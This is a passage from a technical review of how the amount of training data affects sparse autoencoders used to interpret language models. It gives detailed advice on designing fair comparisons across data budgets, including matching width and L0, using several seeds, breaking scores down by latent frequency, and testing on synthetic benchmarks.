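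Ahmed and colleagues compared their four groups in a similar way, counting latents as shared only if both their encoder and decoder similarities were at least 0.8. The autoencoders for adults and children with glioma shared 58.9% of their latents, those for adult and African patients 43.2%, and those for African patients and healthy people 19.2%. The researchers attribute the low overlap for the African group to differences in scanners and image quality. But the African group is also the smallest, and the comparison doesn't show how much the overlap would fall with only 60 of the adult scans.

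Group size can't explain the whole pattern, because the adult autoencoder shared more latents with the one trained on 99 children than with the one trained on 576 healthy people. The overlap may also depend on shared starting weights, without which the directions in two separately trained networks would normally be unrelated. Matching by encoder and by decoder agreed for 99% of latents between the adult and child autoencoders, more than in any of the comparisons by Ghosh and colleagues within a single language model. This suggests that the networks, and perhaps the autoencoders too, started from the same weights.

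Tjuatja and Neubig found that their features varied between runs on the same words, more when they changed the initial weights than when they changed the order of the data. They suspect that different runs find partly different but equally correct sets of features, and propose combining features from several runs. This variation is a minor inconvenience for someone looking for new hypotheses, who can check each feature separately, but a bigger problem for anyone who wants to conclude that a concept is absent.

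### What small studies can't show about coverage

A small study can succeed using only a small fraction of its latents. When *BehaviorBox* compares the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, its final list has 13 features out of 3,000 latents. These 13 may be useful to someone choosing between the models, but the list isn't meant to cover everything the models represent. A general autoencoder has to be useful for questions nobody had in mind when training it, so the quality of all its latents matters.

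Rare concepts show the difference most clearly. If an unusual form of tumour occurs in one patient in 200, a group of 60 patients has a 74% chance of containing no case, while a group of 1,251 has about a 0.2% chance. If a topic appears in one astrophysics abstract in 100,000, a set of 272,000 abstracts contains fewer than three examples on average. An autoencoder trained on these sets could have excellent latents for common tumours and topics but none for the rare ones, and tests on the common ones would not reveal the gap.

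A researcher planning a small study should therefore estimate how many separate documents, patients or protein families contain the concept, rather than copy the number of vectors from another field. A small autoencoder is worth trying if hundreds contain it, especially when there are labels that the training didn't use. If only two or three contain it, adding latents or passes over the data won't help, and a missing latent isn't evidence that the model lacks the concept.

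## How should two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data be compared?

A fair comparison changes only the amount of data, repeats every setting with several seeds, and judges the overlap between latents against the overlap of two full-data runs. Neither of the two main experiments did all of this. Koriagin and colleagues separated unique activations from presentations but trained each setting once and didn't match latents. Ghosh and colleagues matched latents but had no second full-data run to compare with. A more complete comparison would follow these steps:

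1. State the claim, including the measure and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Fix the language model, layer, dictionary width, L0 and held-out text.
3. Vary unique activations and presentations separately.
4. Train every setting with several seeds.
5. Report several measures with confidence intervals, broken down by how often the latents fire.
6. Match latents between budgets, and compare the result with matches between runs that had the same budget but different seeds.

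### State the claim

The claim "fifty million activations are enough" is too vague to test. A testable version would be: "For BatchTopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents and k = 80 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, cutting the number of unique activations from 500 million to 50 million lowers the automated interpretability score by less than 0.02, when both autoencoders are trained on 500 million activations, counting repeats."

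Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results, because which autoencoder looks better often depends on the measure. Chanin measured how closely benchmark scores agree when ranking autoencoders. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders and 0.08, close to no agreement, for four similar ones. Autoencoders that differ only in their training data are probably similar too, so someone who chose among eight measures after seeing the results could find support for almost any conclusion.

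### Keep the width the same

A wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily, which is why Gao and colleagues consider comparisons of error across widths unfair. The autoencoder represents each activation by which latents are active and how strongly. When 32 latents are active (k = 32), the choice of latents can carry up to about 330 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and about 426 bits in a dictionary of 131,072. The wider dictionary can therefore describe each activation in more detail even if its latents are no more meaningful.

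A difference in width can outweigh a tenfold difference in data. In the experiment by Koriagin and colleagues, the best autoencoder with 128,000 latents and 128 million presentations had an explained variance of 0.673, while the best one with 16,000 latents and 1.28 billion presentations had 0.653. Someone who compared the two without accounting for width would wrongly conclude that less training is better.

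### Match L0

L0, the average number of latents active per token, affects both the scores and the features. Gao and colleagues found that with more active latents, simple word patterns described the latents less well, but the probe loss improved. If two autoencoders differ in L0, one can therefore score worse on one measure and better on another, even when both were trained on the same amount of data.

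A wrong L0 can also make an autoencoder mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) discusses this problem, and Koriagin and colleagues cite it as a reason for holding sparsity fixed. For example, features A and B might have perpendicular directions a and b of length one, with half of the activations containing only A and the other half containing both. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one at a time. If the latents point along a and b, the autoencoder has to leave out one feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.5. If they point along a and a + b, the error is zero, so training favours a latent that mixes A and B. If the autoencoder could use both latents at once, the correct pair would also have zero error.

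L0 can change with the data budget even when the sparsity penalty is fixed. In the narrower ReLU autoencoder that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B with the weakest penalty, L0 fell from 1,400 with 5 million activations to 1,290 with 500 million. In the wider ones, it rose. One solution is to adjust the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. Another is to train autoencoders with several penalties at each budget, plot their scores against L0, and compare the curves at equal L0.

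Several values of L0 are worth testing because the effect of data may depend on L0. For the BatchTopK autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million activations raised the interpretability score by 0.014 at an L0 of about 86 but lowered it by 0.016 at about 172. This reversal may be chance, since each figure comes from a single pair of runs and is no larger than the evaluation noise, but averaging over the two settings would hide it.

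### Finish the learning-rate schedule

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished short run, and its learning rate can be much higher. Koriagin and colleagues raise the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first tenth of training, then lower it along a cosine curve to 10⁻⁶. Halfway through a run of 1.28 billion presentations, the learning rate is still about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At the end of a run planned for 640 million presentations, after the same number of activations, it is 10⁻⁶.

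Short and long runs may need different peak learning rates. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for reaching a low error with limited compute. If all data budgets share one rate, part of the measured gap may arise because that rate suits one budget better. Researchers can avoid this by tuning the rate separately for each budget, with equal effort and with seeds they don't use in the final comparison.

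### Separate variety from training

The schedule problem disappears if every run trains on the same total number of activations, counting repeats, and only the number of unique activations changes. Three settings are enough to measure the effect of longer training as well: 50 million unique activations used once, the same 50 million used ten times, and 500 million used once. Comparing the first two shows the effect of more training, and comparing the last two shows the effect of more variety.

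In the results of Koriagin and colleagues for 128,000 latents, nearly all of the gain in explained variance from a tenfold larger run came from longer training, not from more unique activations. Going from 128 million presentations to 1.28 billion raised explained variance from at most 0.673 to 0.720. A buffer of 160 million unique activations, used eight times, came within 0.005 of the 0.720, so at least 0.042 of the gain was available with only slightly more than 128 million unique activations.

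The comparison should also control the number of documents, because adding activations from the same texts tests something different from adding new texts. The held-out text should come from documents that no run trained on, since neighbouring activations from one document resemble each other. Each seed should have its own random subset of the data, starting weights and data order. If seeds share a subset, an unusual one could affect every run at that data budget.

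### Count the dead latents

Interpretability scores usually cover only live latents, so researchers should also report how many latents are live. That number is also sensitive to differences between autoencoders. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoder designs with three seeds each, the fraction of live latents separated the designs more clearly than any of the other 33 scores.

Researchers should count dead latents after training, using the same text for every training budget. The count depends on how much text is used, because some latents that look dead fire only rarely. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing at all in a sample of that size.

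### Break the results down by frequency

Average scores can hide the loss of rare features, which are most likely to suffer from a small dataset. Suppose 90% of an autoencoder's latents are common and score 0.84 at both dataset sizes. The other 10% are rare and score 0.80 with the larger dataset but 0.65 with the smaller one. The overall average falls by only 0.015, from 0.836 to 0.821, which is slightly less than the smallest reliable difference between two single evaluations.

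A random sample of 1,000 latents would contain about 100 of the rare ones, so their average would be about three times as noisy as the overall average. A drop of 0.15 would still be easy to see. To detect smaller effects, researchers can draw the same number of latents from every frequency group. They also need enough text, because finding 20 examples of a latent that fires once in a million tokens takes about 20 million tokens.

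Grouping latents by frequency is most informative if the groups reflect how many examples of each latent the smaller training set contains. With 5 million activations, a latent that fires on one activation in 500,000 has about 10 examples, and one that fires on one in 5,000 has about 1,000. These two frequencies could serve as the boundaries between rare, medium and common latents. When researchers match latents between two autoencoders, they should take the frequency from the full-data run, because a poorly trained latent may fire too often or too rarely. They should also report how many latents each group contains, since a smaller dataset may change that number.

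### How many runs are needed?

The number of runs depends on how much the score varies from one training run to the next. Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.004 when he repeated the automated interpretability test on the same autoencoder. That is only the evaluation noise. He doesn't give an absolute figure for the differences between training seeds, so the example here assumes a standard deviation of 0.010. Together with an evaluation noise of 0.004, the standard deviation of a single score is

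σ = √(0.010² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.011

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each budget needs approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs. For δ = 0.02, this gives 4.6, which rounds up to five. The formula treats σ as known, but in practice researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs. Allowing for this with a t-test raises the number to six. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumed spreads.

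| Assumed standard deviation between training runs | Runs per budget to detect a difference of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3 |
| 0.010 | 6 |
| 0.020 | 18 |

With a spread of 0.010 and only three runs per budget, a researcher would detect a true difference of 0.02 only about 40% of the time. Chanin gives a formula for how large the observed difference must be when each side has several scores. It works out at 2.27 standard deviations for three scores per side and 1.46 for five. (His paper states 1.6 and 1.0, which is lower than his own formula gives.)

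Repeating the evaluation on the same autoencoders hardly helps, because most of the variation comes from training. Evaluating each autoencoder ten times would reduce σ only from 0.0108 to 0.0101, and the comparison would still need six training runs for each amount of data.

The spread is hard to estimate from a small pilot. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 0.010, the true value could plausibly be between 0.006 and 0.029, and at the upper end you would need more than 30 runs per budget. The spread also depends on the measure. In Chanin's experiment with Matryoshka autoencoders, differences between training seeds accounted for 71% of the variance in sparse probing with k = 1 but less than 1% of the variance in explained variance. Two or three runs may therefore be enough to compare reconstruction but far too few to compare probing results.

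A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two budgets are equally good. Suppose the full-data runs score 0.005 higher on average, and σ is 0.011. With three runs per budget, the 95% confidence interval for the difference goes from about −0.019 to 0.029, so a loss of 0.02 is still possible. With six runs per budget, it goes from −0.009 to 0.019, which just rules out a loss of 0.02. The difference isn't significant in either case, but only the second experiment supports the claim stated at the start.

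Many groups have enough compute to train six autoencoders on each of two amounts of data. Chanin trained 12 autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using 300 million tokens for each, in about 36 hours on one H100 GPU. Evaluating them at many checkpoints took much longer than training them, so evaluating only the finished autoencoders saves a lot of time.

Showing every run's score is better than showing only the average. When Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data, each one had either about 15 or about 5 latents that agreed between runs without matching any true feature. None had a number in between, so an average of 10 would not describe any of the runs.

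### A control for matched latents

The overlap between a small and a full run is hard to interpret without the overlap between two full runs. The overlap between two small runs is also worth measuring. Suppose two full runs share 55% of their latents, a small and a full run share 40%, and two small runs share 32%. Then 45% of a full run's latents have no match in the other full run, even with no cut in data. Cutting the data accounts for another 15 percentage points. The small runs share only 32% of their latents with each other, so they haven't all learned the same alternative set of features.

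All the runs in this comparison need independent starting weights, because shared ones can make latents match for reasons unrelated to learning. But when comparing benchmark scores, it can be useful to share a seed between a small run and a full run. If some starting weights lead to higher scores at both data sizes, subtracting the two scores cancels part of that variation.

Six full runs form 15 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, since each run appears in five of them. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. One solution is to resample whole runs instead of pairs.

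### Tests with known features

Researchers can check whether an autoencoder has found the right features when they use artificial activations, because they choose the features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set-up with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent.

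They recommend autoencoders with 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They measure success in three ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs.
- Uniqueness is the number of different true features that the latents match best, divided by the number of latents. If four latents match only three different features, it is 0.75.
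- The F1 score tests whether each latent fires when its feature is present and stays silent when it isn't.

The results for two autoencoder designs give another reason not to judge data budgets by reconstruction alone. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best correlation and F1 scores but poor explained variance. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left unexplained, reconstructed well without learning the true features. Explained variance might therefore level off at a different amount of data than feature recovery does. Researchers could test this by varying the number of training samples, normally 200 million.

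The standard set-up would need rarer features for such a test, because its feature frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%, and even the rarest feature occurs about 2,500 times in 5 million samples. Users can change these frequencies in the toolkit. Because the features are known, they can also group the results by true frequency rather than by how often the latents fire. But the samples are independent, so the set-up can't be used to measure the effect of taking many activations from the same document.

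These tests are quick enough to repeat many times. Training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, so training 20 seeds on each of five amounts of data would take at most about 33 hours if every run had 200 million presentations.

The results still depend on how the researchers construct the data. Chanin repeated some of his tests on three modified versions of the benchmark, in which features occurred more often, occurred less often or varied more in strength. The rank correlation between spurious correlation removal and the dictionary's true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. A data requirement that appears in only one version of the benchmark is therefore weak evidence about language models.

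Board games are a compromise between artificial activations and ordinary text. Chanin mentions that Karvonen and colleagues evaluated autoencoders on Othello and chess positions. For a network trained on the moves of a game, researchers can work out the exact position after every move and check whether a latent fires when, for example, a knight is on a particular square. The activations are more realistic than artificial ones because they come from a trained network. However, researchers know only the board position, not how the network represents it, so a missing latent for the knight could mean that the autoencoder failed or that the network doesn't use that feature. Positions within a game are related, so games could also help test whether more moves from the same games are as useful as new games.

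### What the results can support

If a comparison that follows these steps finds a reliable difference, researchers can attribute that difference to the change in data. The conclusion applies to the model, layer, width, L0 and kind of text they tested. Extending it to another layer or a wider dictionary requires further runs.

Two autoencoders can get the same score on a test without having learned the same features. If one has latents for French and chemistry and the other has latents for French and poetry, a test for French would give both the same score. A low overlap between their latents doesn't show that the smaller dataset produced worse ones, since two autoencoders trained on the full dataset also differ. A high overlap is evidence that the latents represent real features, but Marks and colleagues showed with artificial data that it isn't proof.

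A plateau in a score applies only to that measure and the chosen tolerance. When Koriagin and colleagues used Python code, for example, halving the tolerance doubled the sufficient buffer, and doubling the tolerance halved it. A plateau is also weak evidence about features that are too rare for the test. A feature present on one activation in a billion would probably be absent from 500 million activations but would occur about five times in 5 billion. The larger dataset could therefore make that feature learnable without visibly changing the average score.
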